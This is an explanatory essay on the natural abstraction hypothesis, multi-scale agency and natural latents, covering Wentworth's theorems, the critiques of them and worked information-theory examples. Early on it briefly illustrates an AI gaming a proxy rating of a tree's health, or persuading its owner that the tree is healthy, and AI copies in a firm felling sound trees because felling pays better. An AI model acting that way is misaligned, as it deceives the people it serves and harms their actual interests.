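# The natural abstraction hypothesis and multi-scale agency as approaches to alignment

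## What the two approaches try to solve

AI alignment studies how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people have for them. People think in terms of trees, illnesses and neighbours. A machine-learning system starts from numbers, such as the brightness of pixels, and may or may not learn to group them the way people do. This difficulty comes before any question of good or bad goals, because a goal has to be about something.

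The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that a wide range of learning systems converge on roughly the same high-level concepts, including those humans use. If this is true, people could state a goal for an AI system, or find out what goal it has, using concepts they already share with it. Multi-scale theories of agency come from biology, neuroscience and the study of groups. In these theories, an agent is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Each agent consists of smaller agents and may belong to a larger one, so alignment is a relation between agents at different levels.

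### The pointers problem

Suppose a woman wants her old oak to be healthy. She has an AI system look after it and trains the system on her weekly ratings of a photograph of the tree. Watering the roots in a dry summer raises the rating, but so does photographing the oak from its better side, and dyeing the leaves would too. A fungus that hollows the trunk doesn't change the rating until a limb falls. The rating is only a proxy for health, and when the two differ, training rewards the higher rating. A scan of the trunk would catch some of these failures, but its readings are also proxies.

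Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argued that better measurement cannot fully solve this problem, because people care about latent variables in their own models of the world. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. The owner's eyes receive only light, from which she infers the oak, its roots and its health. She cares about the oak's actual health rather than her estimate of it, so a system that merely persuades her the oak is healthy has not helped her. But health is a variable in her model, and an AI system could predict every future photograph from a model of cells, sap pressure and light that has no variable corresponding to "tree" or "healthy".

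The pointers problem is the difficulty of tying an AI's goal to things in the world that humans care about but know only through their own concepts. Wentworth asked which functions of which variables, in the world or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in the human's model, and what "correspond" means.

The designer could have the system adopt the owner's model, but it would then inherit her mistakes about fungi. If the system instead keeps a better model of its own, that model may not define the things she values. Observing her choices will not solve this problem. Those choices depend only on her estimates, and the designer cannot learn from them about forests she cares about but cannot affect. Some latent variables in her model may also correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts.

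Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, pointed out that this name covers several distinct problems. People cannot evaluate whole worlds, their behaviour fits many different sets of values, and a system tasked with satisfying human values might change those values instead. Demski called another problem ontology mismatch, and took it to be Wentworth's main subject. An ontology is the set of concepts a system uses to model the world. Demski's example is depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition, while many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI system might model each of these phenomena in detail but have no variable for depression, and it would then be unclear what a request to reduce depression refers to in the system's model.

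Wentworth proposed translating between the person's ontology and the system's. Demski doubted that a good translation always exists. He preferred to ask whether, by the person's own standards, the system's estimates track what the person cares about, much as a patient may trust an eminent psychiatrist's judgement of her depression more than her own. The natural abstraction hypothesis matters most to someone who hopes for translation, because it gives reason to expect that most of the person's concepts have a counterpart in the system's ontology.

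### Identical predictions from different concepts

The rest of the subject relies on four terms, which coin flips can illustrate. Entropy measures uncertainty. The next flip of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, compared with about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten and zero for a coin with two heads. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another. If a bent coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, getting heads on the first flip raises the chance of heads on the second from 1/2 to 2/3, and the two flips share about 0.08 bits of mutual information. Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, for someone who knows the third, learning one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Two flips of the bent coin are conditionally independent given its probability of heads.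 Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so a bet on a fair coin that gains three points on heads and loses one on tails has an expected utility of one point. An expected-utility maximiser ranks outcomes by one numerical function and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Wentworth used an agent of this kind as his simplified human.

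The bent coin also shows how two observers can agree on every prediction while holding different concepts. One gambler believes that the coin has a fixed, hidden bias, and she starts with no idea what it is. A second gambler believes instead that the chance of heads depends on the past flips: after *h* heads in *n* flips, the chance of another head is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The first gambler gets the same number when she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, so no run of flips can show which of them is right. But if she asks him for a coin with a bias of 0.7, she is referring to a quantity that his model does not contain. He could use the long-run share of heads as a substitute. It is an open question whether concepts in general can be reconstructed this way.

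The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the general point about language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out his best-known example in full. A translator meets a speaker of an unknown language, who says "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She tests whether the word means "rabbit" by pointing at other rabbits, and at an owl, and noting when the speaker agrees. The responses fit "rabbit", but they also fit "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there is a rabbit part. She might point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Even a yes would not settle the meaning, because the words she takes for "is the same as" could mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

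Quine concluded from this that there is no fact about which translation is right. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence leaves every scientific theory open in this way, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation stays open even after someone has settled on a complete theory of nature. His reply assumes that only observable behaviour can fix meaning. That assumption fits AI badly, since researchers can examine the inside of a neural network, though they cannot assume they will find human concepts there.

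Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, need only the weaker claim that models with the same predictions can differ radically inside. They contrast this with the fact that communication works. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the narrowing down of possible meanings before they hear the word. Quine attributed successful translation to the translator's charitable assumption that she and the speaker see the world the same way. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which one agent's concepts must be recoverable from another's, whatever either agent assumes.

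### The natural abstraction hypothesis as three claims

In April 2021 Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, which he split into three claims. Each claim could be false even if the other two were true.

One of them, which he called abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. A gear contains an immense number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle of rotation. Likewise, the exact positions of the molecules in an oak make no practical difference a mile away, because the noise of everything in between wipes out that information.

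Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The world might instead compress well into summaries that no human language has words for. Abstractability would then be true but of little use to the owner of the oak.

Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. Two systems that give the same answers could still be a counterexample if they use different summaries internally.

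Abstractability and human-compatibility are empirical claims. Wentworth proposed to test them by simulating a realistic system in low-level detail, computing which information survives at a distance, and checking whether people recognise the result. He regarded convergence as more mathematical, and ideally wanted a proof of which learners acquire which summaries in which environments, with experiments helping to discover what the theorems should be. A theorem holds wherever its conditions are met, but it cannot show that trees meet them, and still less that a more abstract concept such as justice does. A neuron that responds to trees is evidence about the network that contains it, but does not settle what a very different kind of learner would do.

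Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) argues that learners converge on similar concepts because their capacity is limited. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest as well as anything could, but nothing in it would mark out the trees, so predictive success does not guarantee a concept of "tree". The simulation can work without summaries because it includes all the detail. Any system that can be built in the near future has to keep less, and the most efficient information to keep is whatever stays relevant in many places. Wentworth uses this to explain why researchers find a single neuron or a simple direction of activity that responds to trees in many neural networks, even though developers train those networks only to predict. The argument does not show that a learner without capacity limits would converge on the same concepts.

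### Agents made of agents

The multi-scale claim is that cells, persons, firms and groups of AI systems can each be described as agents. To be more than a figure of speech, the claim needs a definition of a goal. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, took one from control engineering in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019). He defines a goal as a state that a feedback system works to reach and to restore after a disturbance. A cell that keeps its internal chemistry steady has goals in this sense. So does the mass of cells that regrows a salamander's leg and stops when the leg is complete, although no single cell represents the leg's length.

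A person is then a large group of cells with goals that belong to the whole. Levin (2023) holds in *Bioelectric networks* that all intelligence is collective in this way. Researchers call the smaller agents subagents and the agent they make up a superagent. A theory is scale-free if it describes every level in the same terms.

Alignment between levels can fail even when each level looks orderly by itself. Levin treats cancer as such a failure, in which cells stop contributing to the body's plan and pursue the goals of single cells. Something similar could happen if the oak's owner hired a tree-care firm that runs many copies of one AI system, some to diagnose, some to schedule the work and some to send the bills. Every copy might follow its instructions while the firm as a whole fells sound trees, because felling pays better than pruning. Asking whether "the AI" is aligned would miss the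 misalignment between the firm and its customer. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, counts institutions, markets, cultures and the separate drives within one AI among the things to align.

Levin thinks a metaphor is justified only when it improves prediction and control in new experiments. His own cases are mostly embryos and regenerating animals, so applying his approach to firms and AI systems requires separate evidence.

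### How the approaches began

Wentworth came to abstraction through questions about agents. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he told host Daniel Filan that he began with bacteria and financial markets. Biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information and making decisions, but their models of it are systems of equations that include no goals or beliefs. He wanted a way to get from these equations to a description of the bacterium's goals.

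He was also puzzled that an ideal market is not an expected-utility maximiser, even though others cannot exploit it for a sure profit. Certain theorems appear to show that any trader who cannot be exploited in this way must be one. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares in each of two companies, and later hold 150 in each. The price at which they will now swap one company's shares for the other's depends on how they got there, because different routes leave the wealth with different people. No single ranking of outcomes can therefore describe the market, though it certainly looks like something that makes choices.

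Wentworth then turned to abstraction. *Alignment By Default* and *The Pointers Problem* date from 2020, and the three claims date from spring 2021. In March 2023 outside researchers published *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, in which they wrote out proofs for several of his results and criticised the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. Wentworth and David Lorell published their theorems on translation in September 2025.

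Levin developed his account over the same years, first in the 2019 paper and then in a broader 2022 framework. Advocates of the multi-scale idea in AI alignment include Richard Ngo, who is working towards a scale-free theory of agency, Jan Kulveit, who writes about hierarchies of agents, and Emmett Shear, with his company Softmax. Both fields are small. The Shallow Review estimates five to ten full-time researchers for multi-scale work and related areas, and one to ten under *Natural abstractions*.

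### Found or chosen

Both approaches depend on knowing which units exist independently of the observer and which the observer chooses. These units are concepts in the natural abstraction hypothesis and agents in multi-scale agency.

When Wentworth announced his project, readers objected that cultures and even academic fields divide the world into different concepts, although human brains are nearly identical. He conceded that needs and surroundings affect which concepts a mind picks up. For example, people on an equatorial island may never form a concept of snow. But he claimed that the available concepts form an approximately discrete set, so nobody has a concept that is almost, but not quite, the usual one of snow. An observer's needs would then affect which of these concepts it learns, but not which ones are available. This is easier to believe of snow than of justice, which plausibly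 owes a good deal to human instincts and history. If the set is not discrete, a system given a few examples could learn a concept slightly different from the intended one, and a powerful system that pursues the wrong concept may do a great deal of damage.

Levin's answer for agents is more mixed. Levin (2022) argues in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* that estimates of a system's intelligence depend on the observer, but that experiments show which way of influencing the system works best. An engineer has to rewire a clock, can reset a thermostat, and would do better to train a dog or reason with a person. Attributing hopes to the thermostat gives the engineer no extra control over it, and treating the dog as clockwork gives less control than training it. Two researchers with different purposes could still divide the same firm, or the same cluster of AI systems, into different agents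 and both get good experimental results. Anyone who defines alignment as a relation between levels then has to say whose division counts.

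## Abstraction as information that survives at a distance

If we recorded the position and velocity of every molecule in a sealed, insulated box of air as exactly as physics allows, the record would soon be useless for predicting where any given molecule will be, because each collision magnifies its small errors. An hour later, the record would be useful only for the air's total energy, number of molecules and volume. These don't change while the box stays sealed, and together they determine the air's temperature, pressure and density.

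Between 2020 and 2022 Wentworth tried to build a general definition of abstraction on cases like this one. An abstraction would be a summary of the information about a system that stays relevant far away from it, in time as well as in space.

The definition is hard to apply directly. To compute which details of a block of wood matter at a distance, someone could divide the block into patches and tabulate the probability of every combination of their states. With 100 patches and ten possible states for each, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Wentworth looked for theorems that would narrow down the form of the answer before calculating it.

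### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. It treats the space between a source and a distant observer as a series of nested layers, such as the shells of air around a hot toaster. Each layer is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes everything inside it statistically independent of everything outside. If *M*₀ is the source and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on are the layers, then *M*₂ carries information about the source only through *M*₁, just as the third player hears the message only from the second.

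It follows that mutual information with the source can only fall from one layer to the next:

I(*M*₀; *M*₁) ≥ I(*M*₀; *M*₂) ≥ I(*M*₀; *M*₃) ≥ …

Mutual information can't go below zero, so if it starts out finite it has to settle at some limit. Close to the limit each link loses almost nothing. The loss between *M*ₙ and *M*ₙ₊₁ is the amount that *M*ₙ would still reveal about the source to someone who already knew *M*ₙ₊₁. If that amount is exactly zero, both layers imply the same probabilities for the source:

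P(*M*₀ | *M*ₙ) = P(*M*₀ | *M*ₙ₊₁)

An observer can then calculate the same quantity from either layer, and this quantity carries all the information that gets through. Wentworth calls this equality a deterministic constraint. In the whispering game, the length of the message would be an example if every player reproduced it exactly. The quantity may change form along the way. Air some distance from the toaster is cooler than the toaster, but an observer who knows how much cooler can correct for the difference.

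A chain that starts with two fair coin flips illustrates the theorem. Each link copies the first result exactly and gets the second wrong one time in ten.

| Links from the source | Chance that the second result is still right | Information about the source, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.000 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.531 |
| 2 | 82% | 1.320 |
| 5 | 66% | 1.079 |
| 10 | 55% | 1.008 |
| 20 | 51% | 1.000 |

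The first flip contributes one bit at every distance, while the second's contribution shrinks towards zero, so someone far down the line knows the first result for certain but can only guess at the second. No two layers ever imply exactly the same probabilities, so the equality between neighbouring layers holds only in the limit. For example, the second result has a 55.4% chance of being right after ten links and a 54.3% chance after eleven.

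Information can travel indefinitely without any exact constraint, as Wentworth showed with pieces of string. Suppose someone cuts two pieces to match the length of an original, throws the original away, then cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error of about a millimetre, so no piece exactly matches the one it was copied from. But the number of pieces doubles each time, so their average length drifts less and less. After any number of generations, the average still estimates the original length at least as well as one direct copy with an error of a millimetre. With only one piece per generation, the errors would accumulate without limit.

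The theorem puts no limit on how much information survives. If every link in the example copied both flips exactly, the theorem would still hold, and the "summary" would be the entire source. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023) stressed this point. Wentworth had sometimes cited the theorem as if it did set such a limit.

Lang had earlier called the mathematics "pretty tautological" in a comment on *The Telephone Theorem*. In his summary, all an observer needs from a layer is the probabilities it implies for the source, and uncertainty about the source eventually levels off. He thought Wentworth wanted quantities such as pressure or volume instead of those probabilities, but saw no general method of finding them. He also noticed that the proof concerns predicting one fixed source from ever more distant layers. An abstraction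 should tell someone who knows the source which details to discard when predicting many distant things, and Lang could not find that in the proof.

### What survives resampling

The summary given by the Telephone Theorem depends on the choice of layers. Using shells of air around a toaster as the layers may give a different summary from using successive moments in its history. In early 2022 Wentworth proposed a definition that needs no such choice. Chan, Lang and Jenner named the idea behind it the redundant information hypothesis, under which natural abstractions are functions of information that many separate parts of a system contain. For example, an observer could estimate a spinning gear's speed from any patch of its surface a few nanometres wide by averaging the motion of the hundred or so atoms there.

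Wentworth defined redundant information precisely, using a procedure that starts with a set of variables and their joint probabilities. Each step picks one variable at random, erases its value, and draws a new one from its probabilities given the values of all the other variables. The redundant information is whatever the values still reveal about the initial ones after many steps.

Suppose the variables are a coin on a table and a written note of how it landed. If the note is always accurate, resampling either one from the other reproduces the original result, so the result survives forever. If the note is wrong one time in ten, each resampling acts like another link in the chain above, and after about twenty almost no information about the original result remains. Wentworth's other example is a collection of human genomes. A resampled genome must match the others wherever they all agree.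 But if one person in ten carries a mutation, a resampled genome carries it with a probability of about 10%, and repeated resampling soon removes any trace of who had it at the start.

Wentworth argued that this definition contains the earlier one. If an observer can work out the gear's speed from any single layer of metal, erasing one patch doesn't destroy that information, because the other layers still determine the speed. Information that survives at a distance should therefore survive resampling, for any choice of layers. Someone who knows everything that survives resampling should be able to treat the rattling of distant patches as independent.

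Redundancy alone doesn't pick out individual concepts. A gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, and so is their product, which nobody uses as a concept. The hypothesis therefore also needs the claim that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set.

Enough resampling also eventually destroys all information about the starting point in a finite system where every combination of values is possible. Wentworth considered a stick and a large number of independent measurements of it. With 10,000 measurements, each off by about a millimetre, the length drifts by roughly 0.14 millimetres in 100 rounds of resampling and by 14 millimetres in a million. Information can therefore survive for a long time relative to the number of variables. To make it survive perfectly, Wentworth assumed infinitely many variables, and hoped that a mathematician would later work out the order in which to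 take the limits.

### The generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

A complete account of what information survives would not explain how the remaining details behave once someone knows the summary. Wentworth hoped to explain this with a classical result in statistics. When a researcher estimates the mean and variance of a bell curve from a sample, the sample's own mean and variance contain all the relevant information, however large the sample is. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

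The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem identifies the distributions that allow this. For independent draws from one distribution, a summary of fixed size exists only if the distribution has the form

P(*x* | θ) = *h*(*x*) exp(*u*(θ) · *g*(*x*)) / *Z*(θ)

Here θ stands for the unknown parameters, *g*(*x*) for the numbers to add up over the sample, and *u*(θ) for their weights. The factor *h*(*x*) does not depend on the parameters, and *Z*(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Distributions of this form make up the exponential family, which includes the bell curve and the usual distribution of molecular energies in a gas.

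In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021), Wentworth extended the theorem to variables that influence one another, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others. If *D* numbers summarise everything that the variables reveal about θ, then all the variables must fit the exponential form except for at most *D* of them and their near neighbours. For a circuit of simple logic gates, this means fewer than 36 exceptions per number in the summary, so a ten-number summary of a million gates would leave fewer than 360 outside the form.

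Wentworth accepted a commenter's correction that the result also requires the range of possible values not to depend on θ. For example, if every draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest draw contains all the sample's information about θ, yet the distribution is not in the exponential family.

The theorem was meant to make abstractions easier to compute and to use in calculations, as similar formulas do in the physics of gases. In *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022), Wentworth gave two partial arguments that low-level details, given the abstraction, should follow such a formula. The first starts from the fact that passing information through layers mixes probabilities, which cannot reduce entropy. Everything except the conserved quantities should therefore drift towards the most uncertain distribution compatible with those quantities, which has the exponential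 form. The second applies the generalised theorem to whatever survives resampling.

Wentworth described the first argument as hand-wavy. He also warned that resampling and the Telephone Theorem may no longer give the same abstractions once approximation is involved. He later reported a proof of the connection, but the proof turned out to be wrong. He told Chan, Lang and Jenner there was an 80% chance that the whole statement was false.

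### The critiques of March 2023

Chan, Lang and Jenner were the first to publish full proofs of the Telephone Theorem and the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, about a year and a half after Wentworth's versions. The results on redundancy remained sketches. Wentworth told them that one of these sketches was incorrect and that the theorem it was meant to prove might be false.

Their larger complaint was that even the sound theorems do not support the claims that matter. None of them shows that any learner would acquire these abstractions, which is what convergence requires. Nor do they divide the surviving information into separate concepts or show that it is small. Wentworth had written that abstractability was "now basically proven", but added in the same passage that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner answered that the claim was precisely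 about that dimension. They thought that belief in the hypothesis should rest mostly on examples and experiments.

The infinite limit also troubled them because a theory that keeps only what survives at infinite distance would discard the concepts it was supposed to explain. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would erase all information about the gear before it reached another galaxy. Useful abstractions apply at intermediate distances, and the theorems did not establish whether those distances fall into distinct levels or vary continuously.

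Another gap was that mutual information does not measure how hard a representation is to read. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, yet is useless to anyone who can't decipher it. Two AI systems could likewise hold the same information about trees in forms that nobody could practically translate, although the hope for alignment was that translation would be easy.

The definitions also depend on the choice of variables. In an example from the critique, two particles lie on a line, either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. The sign of one position gives the sign of the other, so the system contains redundant information. Physicists also describe such particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and in those variables the redundancy disappears.

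Nearly two years after Wentworth announced his project to test the hypothesis, he had published no major experiment. He had tried to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but mostly failed. He said an attempt to find local abstractions in an image-generating network went well. He wrote up neither experiment, so outsiders could not check them.

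Later that month Nate Soares, who had worked on a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a review of his own. He thought the underlying hope was good, and he illustrated it with a gas. Someone with perfect data and unlimited computing power could predict the velocity of a particular molecule a long time from now. With substantially less, even a superintelligence can do no better than the standard statistical distribution for a gas with that energy. Even a far more capable mind would therefore need the concept of energy. Soares wanted to know whether concepts such as "window" are like energy in this respect.

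Soares found that he could not use Wentworth's theorem on resampling, because it requires infinitely many variables and there are only finitely many windows. He constructed a case in which the mutual information in the infinite system differs from the value that ever larger finite systems approach. He remarked that physicists also use loose mathematics, but theirs works in finite cases and breaks down at infinity, while Wentworth's worked at infinity and broke down in finite cases. Soares thought the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem assumed what was in question, since it starts by supposing that a small summary of the data exists. Wentworth agreed in conversation that this was a large gap he had overlooked.

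Soares guessed that any definition of natural abstractions loose enough to include windows would include a great many others, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which of them it used. If so, two minds could both rely on natural abstractions and still have few in common.

### What Wentworth conceded and what he replaced

Wentworth accepted most of the mathematical criticism. He agreed that the results ignored how minds represent abstractions, which had become his main subject. He also agreed that the theory needed finite approximations, which were proving harder than he had expected. He admitted he had been "a bit overexcited" when he called abstractability basically proven. He had assumed from his experience with physics that there are few conserved quantities, but he now considered this unproven and arguably false in general.

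He held his position on the choice of variables. He replied that physical interactions are local, which strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world, and that no sensible description would combine the states of five widely separated patches of space. One of the critics was only partly persuaded, because the centre of mass of a large number of particles is a sensible quantity and combines the positions of all of them.

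Wentworth also defended his informal style, arguing that formalising an idea too early produces rigorous proofs about the wrong definitions. He ran experiments to inform himself rather than to convince others. This is a reasonable way to explore a new subject, but it left other researchers with little evidence they could assess for themselves.

By then he was already changing the theory's foundations. In December 2022 he had proposed defining an abstraction as the smallest latent variable that makes the observed variables independent, and in May 2023 he offered a new result, the Lightcone Theorem, as a possibly better basis. The later theory of natural latents keeps redundancy and independence but imposes them directly on a latent variable and allows for error in finite systems, so it doesn't need an infinite chain of layers or endless resampling. The generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem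 was no longer central, and by the time of the critiques its relevance to abstraction was unclear. The newer theory still starts from a given division of the world into variables.

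## Natural latents: when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

In December 2023, Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents as a new mathematical basis for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Their September 2025 paper contains the clearest version. In it, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a concept that she can compute from Bob's latent variable, whatever that variable is. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent guarantees this and that, unless she knows more about Bob, no other concept does.

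### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob both observe two things, *X*₁ and *X*₂. These could be distant patches of a gas, two photographs of a tree, or one system at two different times. The agents assign the same probability to every combination of values of *X*₁ and *X*₂, although they may disagree about the rest of the world. Each has a latent variable that explains everything the two observables have in common.

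This last requirement is mediation. A latent variable Λ mediates between the observables if they are conditionally independent given Λ:

P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | Λ) = P(*x*₁ | Λ) P(*x*₂ | Λ)

Redundancy is the condition that each observable alone determines the latent variable, so that there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ with

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a picture of it, since any of the patches shows the colour.

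A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a drawing. Alice covers a page with random purple and green lines, then gives Bob a copy with only the green ones, and Bob adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines account for everything the two finished pictures have in common, and anyone can read them off either picture, so they contain exactly the information the pictures share.

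Most real cases satisfy the conditions only roughly, so the theory measures the errors in bits. The redundancy error is the entropy of Λ given just one of the observables. The mediation error is the mutual information between the observables given Λ.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if a latent variable Λ mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a possibly different latent variable Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′.

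This is because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once Λ is known, so anything computed from *X*₁ is also independent of anything computed from *X*₂. Λ′ equals both *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂), so given Λ it must be independent of itself. That is possible only if Λ′ has a single possible value for a given Λ, because if it had two, learning *f*₁(*X*₁) would reveal *f*₂(*X*₂). Each value of Λ therefore determines the value of Λ′.

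The approximate version adds up the errors:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | *X*₁) + H(Λ′ | *X*₂)

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ. The right side contains the mediation error of Λ and the two redundancy errors of Λ′. If all three errors are small, Λ nearly determines Λ′.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains all its information. It is also the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they contain the same information even if one agent measures temperature in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit.

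### Sufficient and necessary

If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is redundant. Bob's variable mediates by assumption, so by the theorem it determines hers. Alice doesn't have to know anything else about how Bob thinks.

Conversely, if Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of any mediator Bob might use as his latent variable, then it is natural. Bob could use *X*₁ itself, which counts as a mediator because someone who already knows *X*₁ can learn nothing more about it from *X*₂. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so her variable must be a function of *X*₂ too. This makes it redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural.

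This half of the result depends on Alice knowing little about Bob. A Bob whose only concept is the raw data is a worst case, and few real learners can store everything they see. If Alice could rule out such a Bob, a weaker condition might be enough. Wentworth and Lorell therefore claim necessity only when there are no further constraints on Bob.

They suggest that scientists could use the result to ensure that their concepts carry over to future theories. Newton's theory of gravity had to remain a good approximation within general relativity because it already predicted so much correctly. Similarly, a concept that is natural over two correctly predicted parts of the world would be recoverable from any later theory that explains how those parts are connected.

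### Two cards and two unreliable bits

Suppose a machine prints two cards. It tosses a coin to choose red or blue and prints both cards in that colour. Then it tosses a separate coin for each card to choose whether to print A or B on it. Each card contains two bits of information, and the cards share one bit, the colour. The table shows some latent variables that an agent could use.

| Latent variable | Entropy in bits | Does it mediate? | Does each card alone determine it? |
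|---|---|---|---|
| The colour | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The colour and the first card's letter | 2 | Yes | No |
| The colour and both letters | 3 | Yes | No |
| The first card's letter | 1 | No | No |
| A constant | 0 | No | Yes |

Only the colour satisfies both conditions. Every mediator in the table includes the colour, so Alice can recover it from any of them. If she had instead chosen the colour together with the first card's letter, Bob might have chosen the colour together with the second card's letter. His model would still predict the cards well, but it would not include the first card's letter.

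Two fair bits that agree 75% of the time have about 0.19 bits of mutual information but no exact natural latent. Redundancy requires some function of the first bit to always equal some function of the second. Since all four combinations of values occur, this is possible only if both functions are constant. But conditioning on a constant doesn't make the bits independent, as a natural latent must.

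Approximate natural latents are little help here. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) calculate the errors of the simplest candidates for any pair of variables. A constant has only a mediation error, equal to the mutual information, which is 0.19 bits for this pair. A copy of one bit mediates perfectly but has a redundancy error of 0.81 bits, because the other bit predicts it poorly. The constant therefore has the smaller error of the two, even though it carries no information about either bit.

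Bits like these are common. Suppose half of a doctor's patients have an illness, and each of two symptoms matches whether a patient has it about 85% of the time, independently of the other. The symptoms then agree 75% of the time. The illness mediates exactly between them, so it is a good concept for the doctor to use. But neither symptom determines it, and another doctor might know only that each symptom makes the other more likely. With a hundred such symptoms in two groups of fifty, either group would show almost for certain whether a patient has the illness, and the illness would be very close to a natural latent. The theorem therefore applies best to concepts with many independent signs.

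### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example of an approximate case. Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whichever side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median. For someone who has seen only the second batch, the first batch's median has an average entropy of about 0.058 bits. Nearly all of this comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about ±0.03, and about 6% of the possible biases lie that close to one half. For those coins, the first batch's median is unpredictable, with an entropy of about one bit.

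The theorem then limits how uncertain someone who knows the bias can be about the median. The mediation error is zero, and counting the redundancy error twice gives a bound of about 0.12 bits. Because the first batch determines its own median exactly, counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The median is not a natural latent. The two batches have nearly 4 bits of mutual information, mostly because each gives a good estimate of how often the coin lands heads, and the median accounts for less than 1 bit of this. Carol could divide the possible biases into narrower bands, but each new boundary makes it more likely that the two batches will point to different bands. At the other extreme, the exact bias mediates perfectly but fails redundancy, because no finite batch can determine all its decimal places.

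The theorem settles part of the disagreement between the gambler who believed in a hidden bias and the one who predicted each flip from a count of past flips. The second gambler needs only his count of heads from the first batch to predict the second batch, so the count is a mediator. Any natural latent between the batches must therefore be a function of his count. If the first gambler asks him for a coin that favours heads, he can nearly always tell from his count whether he has one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that he can do the same for a coin with a bias of exactly 0.7.

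### Older measures of common information

Information theorists had studied both halves of the definition decades earlier. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner measured what two variables have in common by the largest entropy of any redundant variable, meaning any quantity that someone could compute from either of the two alone. In 1975 Aaron Wyner proposed measuring it by the least information about the two variables that a mediator can contain.

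The mutual information is always at least as large as the Gács-Körner measure and at most as large as Wyner's. For the two cards, all three are one bit. For the bits that agree 75% of the time, the Gács-Körner measure is zero, the mutual information is 0.19 bits, and Wyner's measure is about 0.61 bits. The best mediator for these bits has to contain much more information than they share, because it must contain enough about each bit to make the two independent once the mediator is known.

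An exact natural latent exists only when the three measures are equal. Its entropy can't exceed the Gács-Körner measure, because it is redundant, and can't be less than Wyner's, because it mediates. Since the Gács-Körner measure is never larger than Wyner's and the mutual information lies between them, all three must be equal. Conversely, if the largest redundant variable accounts for all the mutual information, the observables are independent given that variable, so it also mediates.

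The exact measures are very sensitive to noise. If the machine printed the second card in the wrong colour one time in a million, the Gács-Körner measure would drop from one bit to zero, because every combination of cards would be possible. In Wentworth and Lorell's approximate version, the first card's colour would still be a natural latent, with an error of about 0.00002 bits. Their paper does not mention either measure, but it adds to the older theory a guarantee about two agents, with an error bound that still holds under this kind of noise.

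### What Alice and Bob must already share

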